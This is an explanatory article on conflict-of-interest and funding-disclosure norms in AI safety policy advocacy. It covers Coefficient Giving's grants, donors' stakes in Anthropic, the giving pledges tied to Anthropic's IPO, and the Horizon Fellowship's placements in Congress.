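# Funding disclosure and conflict-of-interest norms in AI safety policy advocacy

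## What is a conflict of interest, and what can disclosure do about one?

AI safety policy advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, for example by making companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A few donors pay for much of it. They fund fellowships that put technical experts into government offices, think tanks that write briefs for lawmakers, and campaign groups that lobby or spend on elections. Some of these donors own part of a developer (a company that builds advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) or have close personal ties to people who run one. Groups that want lighter rules also have funders, some with a direct commercial stake in the result.

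Legislators can seldom check the technical claims in a brief on AI risk, so it matters who paid for the brief and where its writer used to work. Funding disclosure and conflict-of-interest norms are the laws, written policies and habits that determine how much of this legislators learn, and what organisations do about a problematic tie besides disclosing it.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, a branch of the National Academies, described a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk". The risk, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, is that a secondary interest may unduly influence professional judgement at the expense of a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve. For a doctor,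 it is the patient's welfare; for a researcher, it is the integrity of the research; and by extension, for someone who advises a legislature on AI, it is sound advice. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends, relatives, students and colleagues. Most of them are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, and the committee did not claim that money corrupts more than other secondary interests.

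A conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone's work. An analyst who owns shares in an AI developer and writes about liability rules for developers has a conflict from the start, even if the analysis would have been the same without the shares. If the shares do bias the analysis, the problem is different and worse, closer to misconduct.

People who are told they have a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Others ask critics to judge the work on its merits. The committee answered that many of the people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. It also argued that many decisions are close calls, where acceptance depends on whether the audience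 trusts the person who made them. This last point applies fairly strongly to AI policy, because much of the argument is about future harms and a legislator cannot wait for the outcome to learn whose forecast was honest.

Some conflicts of interest are more serious than others. The likelihood of undue influence rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The potential harm rises with the importance and reach of the decision, and falls when someone independent holds the person to account. Value depends on the recipient's finances, so a $200,000 grant that matters little to a large university could be half the budget of a new think tank. Small gifts can also sway people, sometimes without their noticing.

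Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, doubt that anyone can rank interests in advance like this. Doctors owe duties to patients, students, research participants and employers, and few people would blame a doctor who interrupted routine patient work to comfort their own distressed child. This doubt applies more strongly to advocacy than to medicine. An advocacy group's job is to argue for a position, and a donor who shares that position is not pulling the group away from its job. Think tanks that present their findings as impartial and fellows who draft questions for senators have a clearer primary interest, because other people rely on their judgement. The same grant can therefore create a serious conflict in one organisation and hardly any in another. The advocacy group still has reason to disclose its donors, since its readers need to know whose position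 they are reading.

### Four kinds of tie

Institutional funding, meaning money that a donor or company gives to an organisation, has the widest reach. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, compare sponsorship to a megaphone that multiplies whatever views suit the sponsor. Their example is Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship steered obesity research towards exercise and away from diet. Sponsorship can do this without changing anyone's mind, if the money determines whose work gets done. Funding can also give an organisation an indirect financial interest. If a donor's wealth is in a developer's shares, the future income of the groups that the donor supports depends partly on how the developer fares, even if nobody on their staff owns a share.

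Personal financial interests are those an individual holds, such as shares, stock options, consulting fees and patents. The IPCC (2024), the UN's climate science panel, asks its authors about their investments, including those held through a trust, but lets them leave out broadly diversified funds they do not control. By that test, unsold equity from an old job at an AI developer would count, but a pension fund that contains Google shares would not.

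Bero and Grundy also count personal relationships as conflicts of interest, because the direction of the bias is easy to predict. People tend to help their friends and harm their enemies. The bias usually affects only the decision at hand, unless the person has power over many decisions, as the head of a grant programme does.

Past and expected employment is the hardest kind of tie to define. The IPCC considers only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the mere possibility of applying some day. It excludes past interests once they can no longer reasonably affect behaviour. Other bodies include more. In its review of existing rules for the National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, the Institute of Medicine committee found some that covered the previous three or five years, and US rules for publicly funded health research that covered the next twelve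 months. The IPCC's rule would miss a good deal in AI policy, where an analyst may hope to join a developer next year, or another group with the same donor, without ever putting that hope in writing.

### Whether a strong belief counts

Some people who work on AI safety think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some of their opponents are just as sure that heavy regulation would prevent enormous benefits. Convictions this strong can look like conflicts of interest.

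The IPCC classes a strongly held view as bias rather than a conflict of interest, and manages it by choosing author teams whose views balance one another. It reserves "conflict" for people who could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. Bero and Grundy draw a similar line, using three tests. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, such as by selling shares, but cannot shed their training or past experience. A conflict pushes in a consistent direction, as industry funding tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a dispute. And a conflict can affect a whole field, because a sponsor can repeat a viewpoint across it. They also ask who loses when committees exclude people for their views, and cite an analysis of US drug advisory panels. Every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict in that analysis led to a decision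 that favoured industry, and no panel had excluded an expert for supporting a product.

Wiersma and colleagues take the other side, arguing that status, loyalty and political or religious belief strongly influence behaviour, perhaps more than money does, and that financial and non-financial interests are often entangled. In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, reasoned similarly in a lifelong smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid experts less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy open their paper with this case, which is a problem for the broad definition because it shows how that definition can favour whichever side can hire experts with no prior commitment.

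The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, has settled on a compromise about bias. Under its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, academies that nominate panel members should consider positions the candidates have taken before, but the statement that members sign leaves out bias because the network considers it too subjective to judge.

For AI policy, the narrow answer seems better, with a correction. Bero and Grundy's test of direction is weaker than it looks, since anyone who has read an advocate's earlier work can predict which way the advocate will lean. Their other two tests are more useful because they identify when a belief is tied to money. A donor who funds only people who share a belief amplifies it much as a corporate sponsor would, and an analyst whose salary depends on holding that belief has a material reason not to change their mind. The salary is a conflict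 of interest, while the belief itself calls for balance and candour. This applies equally to people who earn a living by warning about AI and people who earn one by playing down the warnings.

### From silence to refusing the money

The National Academies committee recommended that institutions first collect disclosures, then judge whether a conflict exists and decide whether the person must end it. If the conflict is allowed to continue, the committee recommended that the institution write a plan to manage it, monitor the plan, and respond if the person ignores it. The available responses vary widely in strength.

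Not disclosing a trivial tie is reasonable, since it protects privacy and saves paperwork. But if a larger tie goes undisclosed, neither the employer nor the audience can judge it.

Internal disclosure means telling an employer, a host office or a committee about a tie. Every stronger response depends on it, because nobody can manage a tie they do not know about. The IPCC relies on it heavily. It keeps its authors' forms confidential and tells the public about a conflict only if it could not resolve it and has decided to tolerate it. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which counts merely perceived conflicts as conflicts, also starts from internal lists, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. Outsiders must trust the institution to handle conflicts properly, and the institution must to some extent trust people to report their own ties. In 2008, US Senate staff asked drug companies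 and medical schools separately about payments and compared the answers. They found that three Harvard faculty members had not fully disclosed substantial sums, even after being asked to amend their forms.

Public disclosure shows the tie to the people who rely on the work, and lets journalists and rivals check it. It does not remove the interest, which is why the committee called disclosure "essential but insufficient". A few years ago, AI research had barely begun to disclose conflicts. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. About 15 to 20 per cent of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of all the papers searched had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Because acknowledgements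 do reveal some information, the scarcity of statements is better evidence of a missing convention than of concealment.

In independent review, someone without the tie examines all or part of the work. A good reviewer can catch slanted reasoning, whereas a disclosure line only warns readers that the reasoning might be slanted. But an experienced clinical researcher told the committee that a project involves too many small decisions for a colleague to follow closely. It is also hard to find a reviewer without the same tie where a few donors support many of the specialists.

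Recusal takes the person out of the decision, which suits a bounded matter such as a vote on one grant. It does little about a tie that affects everything the person works on, and an organisation that gets most of its income from one donor cannot recuse itself from that donor. Recusal can also deprive a panel of knowledge it needs, as the InterAcademy Partnership argues in defence of judging each case separately.

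Divestment, usually the sale of shares, ends a financial interest and lets the person keep working. It cannot remove a conflict that comes from a spouse's job or a past employer. Refusing money prevents a funding tie from forming. Some universities accept no tobacco money for research, and several biomedical journals will not publish studies that the tobacco industry paid for. Those who refuse money either give up the work it would have supported or depend on another donor with interests of its own.

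The strongest response is not always appropriate. For example, the committee would allow a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery to help design its first trial if the trial could not be safe without that person. In practice, institutions tend to choose milder responses. A 2004 study by Boyd and colleagues, which the committee reviewed, examined how university committees handled researchers' financial ties. When a conflict needed managing, the most common remedy was disclosure in publications and talks, used in 40 per cent of cases. As of 2009, the committee knew of no evaluation of the different management strategies and had found no systematic assessment of outright prohibitions, so it was unclear whether tougher measures would have worked better.

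### What disclosure is for

People who call for disclosure expect several things from it, and it may achieve some without the others. One is that audiences will discount the advice. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a paper against liability rules can trust it less, look for the opposing case or check the numbers. "Supported by philanthropic donations" is too vague to help a reader do this, but the donor's name, the grant's share of the budget and the donor's holdings might. Even with those details, the reader has to guess how biased the advice is. In experiments by Cain and colleagues (2005), disclosure left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off.

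Disclosure can also deter advisers from forming ties that they expect to see in print. This is the idea behind Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that sunshine is the best disinfectant. The American College of Physicians suggests that before accepting an arrangement, doctors ask themselves what patients, colleagues and the public would think of it. Deterrence can work even if no reader changes their beliefs, but there must be some prospect that somebody will look. The National Academies committee also saw a danger that people would drop valuable collaborations that already have adequate safeguards.

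The committee also counted trust as a purpose of conflict policies, separate from protecting judgement. Building trust can conflict with prompting readers to discount what they read. A disclosure that leads readers to believe a paper less works as a warning but does nothing for the writer's standing, while one that makes the writer seem honest and readers less wary fails as a warning. Disclosure can serve both aims only over a longer period, as readers learn that an organisation's disclosures are complete and that it acts on what it discloses.

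### The organisations and their legal forms

A fellowship programme selects people and pays for them to train or work in policy. A placed fellow works in a government office while an outside organisation pays their salary. Think tanks publish research and recommendations. Grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving, fund other groups. An advocacy group campaigns for particular laws. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or investigates AI incidents. A political committee raises and spends money on elections.

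US disclosure requirements for these organisations depend largely on their legal form. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains. The lobbying limit covers attempts to influence legislation, and the IRS, the US tax agency, does not count actions by executive or administrative bodies as legislation. A charity can therefore press a federal agency over an AI standard without that work counting towards the limit.

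A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare nonprofit. The IRS lets it make lobbying its primary activity and do some election work as long as that stays secondary, but its donors generally can't deduct their contributions. Groups that want the advantages of both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) commonly set up one of each. Both file annual returns that anyone may inspect, but generally neither has to disclose its donors' names publicly.

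A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions to spend on elections independently of candidates, according to *Types of nonconnected PACs* from the FEC, the federal election regulator. It must report its donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money can stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public learns the 501(c)(4)'s name but may never learn who funded it. Political spending of this kind is commonly called dark money.

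A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The charity legally controls the money paid in, but the donor keeps what the IRS calls advisory privileges over where it goes. Public filings show the resulting grant under the charity's name. A think tank can therefore list every institution that funds it and still leave readers unable to tell who chose to support it.

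## Who pays for AI safety policy work, and how is the money tied to AI developers?

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and Tuna chairs it. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four-fifths of the money still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

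Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown faster than its total spending. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, commitments to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. These totals don't separate out AI policy work, which Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead in Washington, and fieldbuilding money also trains people who later advise legislators. Some commitments cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. This may explain how AI commitments could pass $1 billion in 2026 when Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion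 philanthropy boom*, expected Coefficient to give roughly $2 billion to all causes that year, about half of it for global health.

The other funders are smaller or newer to the subject. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars in a typical year, much of it on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for him and a few other donors. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people who want to support AI safety and runs funds that they can pay into, so a think tank that reports a Longview grant has named an adviser but may not have named the person whose money it received. The Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with his wife, Pam, became involved in AI through a broader concern about the power of technology companies. Its original money came from eBay, not from an AI developer.

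The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct tie. This nonprofit controls OpenAI and held about 26 per cent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. One of its main areas, "AI resilience", overlaps with what Coefficient funds. A policy group that accepts the foundation's money is taking it from a charity that is also a developer's controlling shareholder.

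Groups that want lighter rules also get money from AI investors and executives. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

### Stakes in Anthropic

Two of the main donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also among Anthropic's first investors. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz also attended Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

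Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale, their spokesman told the New York Times. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes the Times report at length. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer addresses the couple's private gain, the interest that most people worry about. But the couple did not sell the shares, which may still fund causes they care about. Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders cannot learn who decides when to sell, or whether the proceeds will reach groups that lobby on AI. The same questions apply to Tallinn, because whatever he has kept of his own stake has grown enormously in value since 2021.

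Holden Karnofsky connects Coefficient to Anthropic through his marriage and his job. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders. He was still running Open Philanthropy when she helped start Anthropic in 2021. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025), in a seat that came with an Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI. At Anthropic, he led the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. The new version came out in February 2026.

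The size of the family's interest is now public. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That holding is worth about $20 billion at the $83 price at which Anthropic sold shares in November 2026. A spouse's founding stake in a developer was a serious conflict of interest for the head of a funder that worked on AI, even though nobody knew in 2021 that the shares would be worth so much. Recusal from grants involving Anthropic could have addressed only part of the conflict, because whoever sets a funder's AI strategy affects developers through nearly every grant. Alexander Berger has been Coefficient's chief executive since 2023, so the tie is now mostly between former colleagues. It matters less than it did, but it still gives Coefficient a reason to explain how it handles decisions that affect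 Anthropic.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's filing to go public, which appeared on 26 October 2026, repeats the founders' earlier promise to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases the estimate in its title on the latest private share price. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price less than a month later. The higher share price had raised its value by about two-fifths.

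Anthropic and its people have set aside other pools for giving besides the founders' shares. The table recalculates the figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) at the offer price. The two staff figures are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | "Voluntary, revocable"; founders may have to keep most of their shares for up to a year |
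| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has announced no timetable |
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company's match for staff pledges | About $46 billion | Depends on what staff pledge |

Most of this money may never go to AI policy. The founders have not chosen recipients, and many donors in their circle prefer global health or animal welfare. Anthropic has also ruled out lobbying and political giving by the Public Benefit Fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Anthropic funds political work separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

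For policy groups, the staff pledges probably matter most. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Each employee chooses where to give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which gifts do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. Karnofsky himself has said that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

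Anthropic also works with companies that run donor-advised funds, so public filings will probably not name the donors behind many of these gifts. A think tank could truthfully report that it takes no money from developers even if much of its income came from Anthropic shares.

Anthropic's founders will keep their power over the company after they give away most of their shares. Together they control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters through one special share, and each founder has a say in how to cast that vote as long as they keep at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. A founder who has given away 98 per cent of those shares has a much smaller financial interest in AI rules, but still helps run a company that is subject to them.

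### How indirect exposure works

When a developer's share price falls, donors who hold the shares become poorer and usually give less, as do foundations whose endowments shrink. The groups they support then have to cut staff or find other donors.

Indirect exposure is the degree to which a group's income depends on a developer in this way. An invented example shows the arithmetic. It assumes that:

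- a think tank spends $10 million a year and gets 60 per cent of it, $6 million, from one funder;
- the funder has $1 billion in assets, 40 per cent of which, $400 million, is stock in one developer;
- the funder gives away the same percentage of its assets every year, and when it cuts, it cuts every grant equally;
- the funder's other assets and the think tank's other income stay the same.

If the stock halves, the funder loses $200 million, a fifth of its assets, and cuts the think tank's grant by a fifth, from $6 million to $4.8 million. The think tank's budget falls by 12 per cent, to $8.8 million. That percentage is the funder's share of the budget multiplied by the developer's share of the funder's assets and by the fall in the stock: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.12.

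The result depends on the assumptions. Many foundations base their giving on an average of several years' assets to avoid sudden cuts. With a three-year average, the think tank would lose only 4 per cent in the first year, and the rest later if the stock did not recover. Without averaging, the loss would be 20 per cent if all its other donors also held 40 per cent of their assets in the same developer. That is a real danger for a field whose new donors mostly work in one industry. If the stock doubled in the original example, the budget would grow by 24 per cent, and the developer would then make up 57 per cent of the funder's assets unless the funder sold some shares.

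Suppose the think tank in this example supports a law that would cut the developer's value by 5 per cent. The think tank would lose about $120,000 a year if the law passed, and its own brief would rarely decide whether it did. Losing the funder's goodwill could cost it $6 million. An analyst who softens a paper for financial reasons is therefore much more likely to be thinking of the donor than of the share price. Indirect exposure is less an incentive for any one analyst than a risk shared by many groups, because their budgets can shrink together.

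Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Coefficient because they don't know how much of Good Ventures' wealth is in AI companies or what the unnamed nonprofit intends to do with its Anthropic shares. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that a crash would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just as the need for checks was growing. This is more a forecast than a description of the present, since most of what Coefficient has given away so far came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Any Meta shares left in that fortune also tie it to an AI developer, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, builds advanced models.

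Whether a crash would increase the need for scrutiny depends on its cause. If AI shares fell because a model had caused a disaster, the need would rise as the money ran out. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, some of the work might become less urgent. A funder can protect its grantees from either kind of crash by selling its AI shares while the price is high and investing the proceeds in something unrelated to AI.

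An organisation that hires because it expects donations from Anthropic shareholders is exposed to the company's share price before anyone sells a share. Coefficient has told its grantees to plan for more money, and it is enlarging the field now so that organisations can use a large increase in donations when it comes. In July 2026, when it raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities to $1 billion for the year, it warned that much of the funding it expected depended on very volatile assets.

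The field lost a major funder in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from FTX's Future Fund lost them, and some had to return money. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. To repay customers, FTX's administrators sold about two-thirds of that stake for $884 million in 2024, and later sold the rest. Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, as saying that Anthropic's employees, by contrast, earned their equity legitimately, so nobody would claw back their gifts if the company failed. Groups would still lose future income. The FTX collapse seems to have made the field somewhat more cautious, and the head of the Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too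 much on any one funder.

### Can anyone infer a motive from a tie?

Under the National Academies' definition, a person with a large stake in Anthropic who funds AI policy work has a conflict of interest, regardless of intent. Critics often go further and say that such donors support safety rules to raise the value of their shares. That claim about motive needs evidence beyond the stake itself.

Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI safety before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so a desire to protect Anthropic shares cannot explain how its interest began. It seems more likely that one belief led to both the grants and the investment. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Such statements are easy to make. Giving up billions of dollars in possible profit is harder to explain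 as self-interest, though the secrecy about the recipient weakens this evidence.

Still, the order of events explains only how the funding started. An honestly formed belief can become harder to revise once friends, colleagues and a charitable fortune depend on it. Critics who look at which groups get money today have a better argument. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer quotes a commenter on a forum for effective altruists who predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Critics also point to Karnofsky's argument for safety measures that do not slow companies down, which suits an employer racing to develop AI.

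All of this fits a commercial motive, but it also fits an honest judgement that a campaign for a halt will fail, or that companies adopt cheap safeguards sooner than expensive ones. One rejected application is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The commercial explanation would gain a good deal of support if funders with stakes in Anthropic rejected its harshest critics more often than similar funders without stakes did.

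*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Such a split is hard to reconcile with the charge that the movement works for the company. It is weaker evidence about particular grants, since a funder can criticise Anthropic in public and still prefer mild proposals when choosing whom to support.

The same caution applies to Andreessen Horowitz, on the other side of the debate. Its investments give it a clear conflict of interest over AI rules, but they do not prove that its partners are insincere when they say that heavy regulation would hold back useful technology. They too may have invested because of what they believed. But their profits go to the firm and its investors rather than to charity, so readers have more reason to suspect a commercial motive than they do with Moskovitz and Tuna.

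### Do safety rules protect rich companies?

Critics who make the argument about motive usually also argue that strict rules would help the companies in which the donors have invested. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour. The accusation draws on a long-established and respected economic argument. Many of the costs of obeying a law are the same for small and large companies, so the law burdens small companies more.

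Suppose that testing, reporting and legal advice cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be a tiny expense for Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but it would be half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million a year. Some start-ups would never launch, so the established companies would face less competition. A donor with shares in one of those companies would gain financially, even if they cared only about safety.

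One of the funders' two replies is that any gains are going to charity. This answers the charge of greed, but the funders still have an interest in the share price. A philanthropist who thinks that each extra million dollars will save lives has a strong reason to want the shares to rise, perhaps a stronger one than someone who already has more than they can spend. The reply is also more convincing for a completed transfer, like Moskovitz and Tuna's, than for the founders' pledges, which they can still withdraw.

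The other, better reply is that the rules fall hardest on the largest companies, which is often correct. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic earns many times that, and the start-up in the example would be exempt from those duties. Such a threshold gives small companies an advantage over large ones, the opposite of what the critics predict.

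The reply does not cover every case, since a licensing scheme without a threshold would again make things difficult for small companies. Large developers also differ from one another, and a rule that requires what Anthropic already does would demand little change from Anthropic while its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, it will slow down only if the whole industry does. There is a sound safety argument for that position, since a company that slows alone may be overtaken. The position also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want rules that bind its competitors, and a reader cannot tell from the position alone how much each reason motivates the company.

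The details of a proposal are better evidence of a funder's motives than the proposal's general direction. It is hard to accuse a funder of protecting its investment in Anthropic if it supports both thresholds and rules that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals. Support for requirements that only Anthropic already meets would be more suspicious.

### Dependence on one donor

If the funder in the earlier example sold all its stock in the developer, the think tank would no longer be exposed to the share price, but it would still get 60 per cent of its budget from one source. That dependence can by itself narrow what the think tank says, even if nobody gives an instruction and everyone involved is sincere. The funder tends to choose people who share its view of the problem, and those people hire others like themselves. Staff learn which projects win renewals and propose more of the same.

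In October 2025 Coefficient published an appeal for more funders of AI safety, acknowledging that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asking others to correct its blind spots. Its growth since then has probably added to its influence. It now helps to create organisations that it thinks should exist, and it especially wants founders from leading AI companies, some of whom will still hold shares in those companies. It has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Faster grants help small organisations that are waiting to hire, but they also give colleagues fewer chances to object.

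Money from Anthropic's staff could reduce this dependence or increase it. Thousands of donors choosing independently would support a wider range of groups than one foundation does. But Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes, and many busy donors will want an adviser. If they let Coefficient decide for them, the field will have more donors, but largely the same people will decide where the money goes. Even donors who choose for themselves may share the outlook of the groups already in the field. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation" and says he does not expect it to dominate.

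Organizations sometimes criticize the funders they depend on. Transformer published some of the sharpest criticism of Coefficient and of Anthropic's donors, and disclosed in the same article that Coefficient is its primary funder.

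## Who pays the AI fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies?

Coefficient Giving has also paid for people to work inside the government. In 2022, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of a fellowship that places AI and biotechnology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That project became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington charity that now runs the Horizon Fellowship and raises its own money. Horizon pays the salaries of its fellows in government, who answer technical questions and sometimes help draft bills.

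### How a placement works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's terms for its 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Accepted applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and they spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they look for a host, and most get several offers. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews.

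The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays its fellows' salaries, and the host office directs and supervises their work. Placements usually start in summer. Most last 12 months, and a fellow may get a second term. Junior fellows serve six months and can work only at think tanks. Base pay is $78,000 for a junior fellow, $130,000 for a fellow and at least $190,000 for a senior fellow. All of them also get $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Horizon counts more than 100 current and former fellows. More than 80 had received full-time placements by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

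Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), a profile on a website for grant seekers. It also turns away donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The ban on corporate money is easy to apply, but it would not stop an Anthropic executive from giving personally. The other rule requires Horizon to judge donors' intentions, which is hard because most people who fund AI fellowships have views on AI.

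The host controls a fellow's daily work, which is a safeguard because no donor tells the fellow what to write. But Horizon chooses who enters the pool and what they learn before they start. Fellows also have their careers to think about. Over 90 per cent of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, some of them at think tanks that share Horizon's donors.

### The Politico investigation

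In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought Horizon to wide attention. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing scheme for AI companies and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

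Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Some were at RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded directly.

Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members of Congress about technology. Photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide on the Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Politico showed that the fellows had access and did substantive work,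 but it did not show that any senator took a different position because of a fellow.

The critics in the article worried mostly about which risks Congress would hear of. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a well-organised network focused on human extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the White House, objected that lawmakers might not know about the conflicts of interest behind the advice.

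Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. This doesn't prove that either organization did anything wrong, but Open Philanthropy could have given its total as of a specific date.

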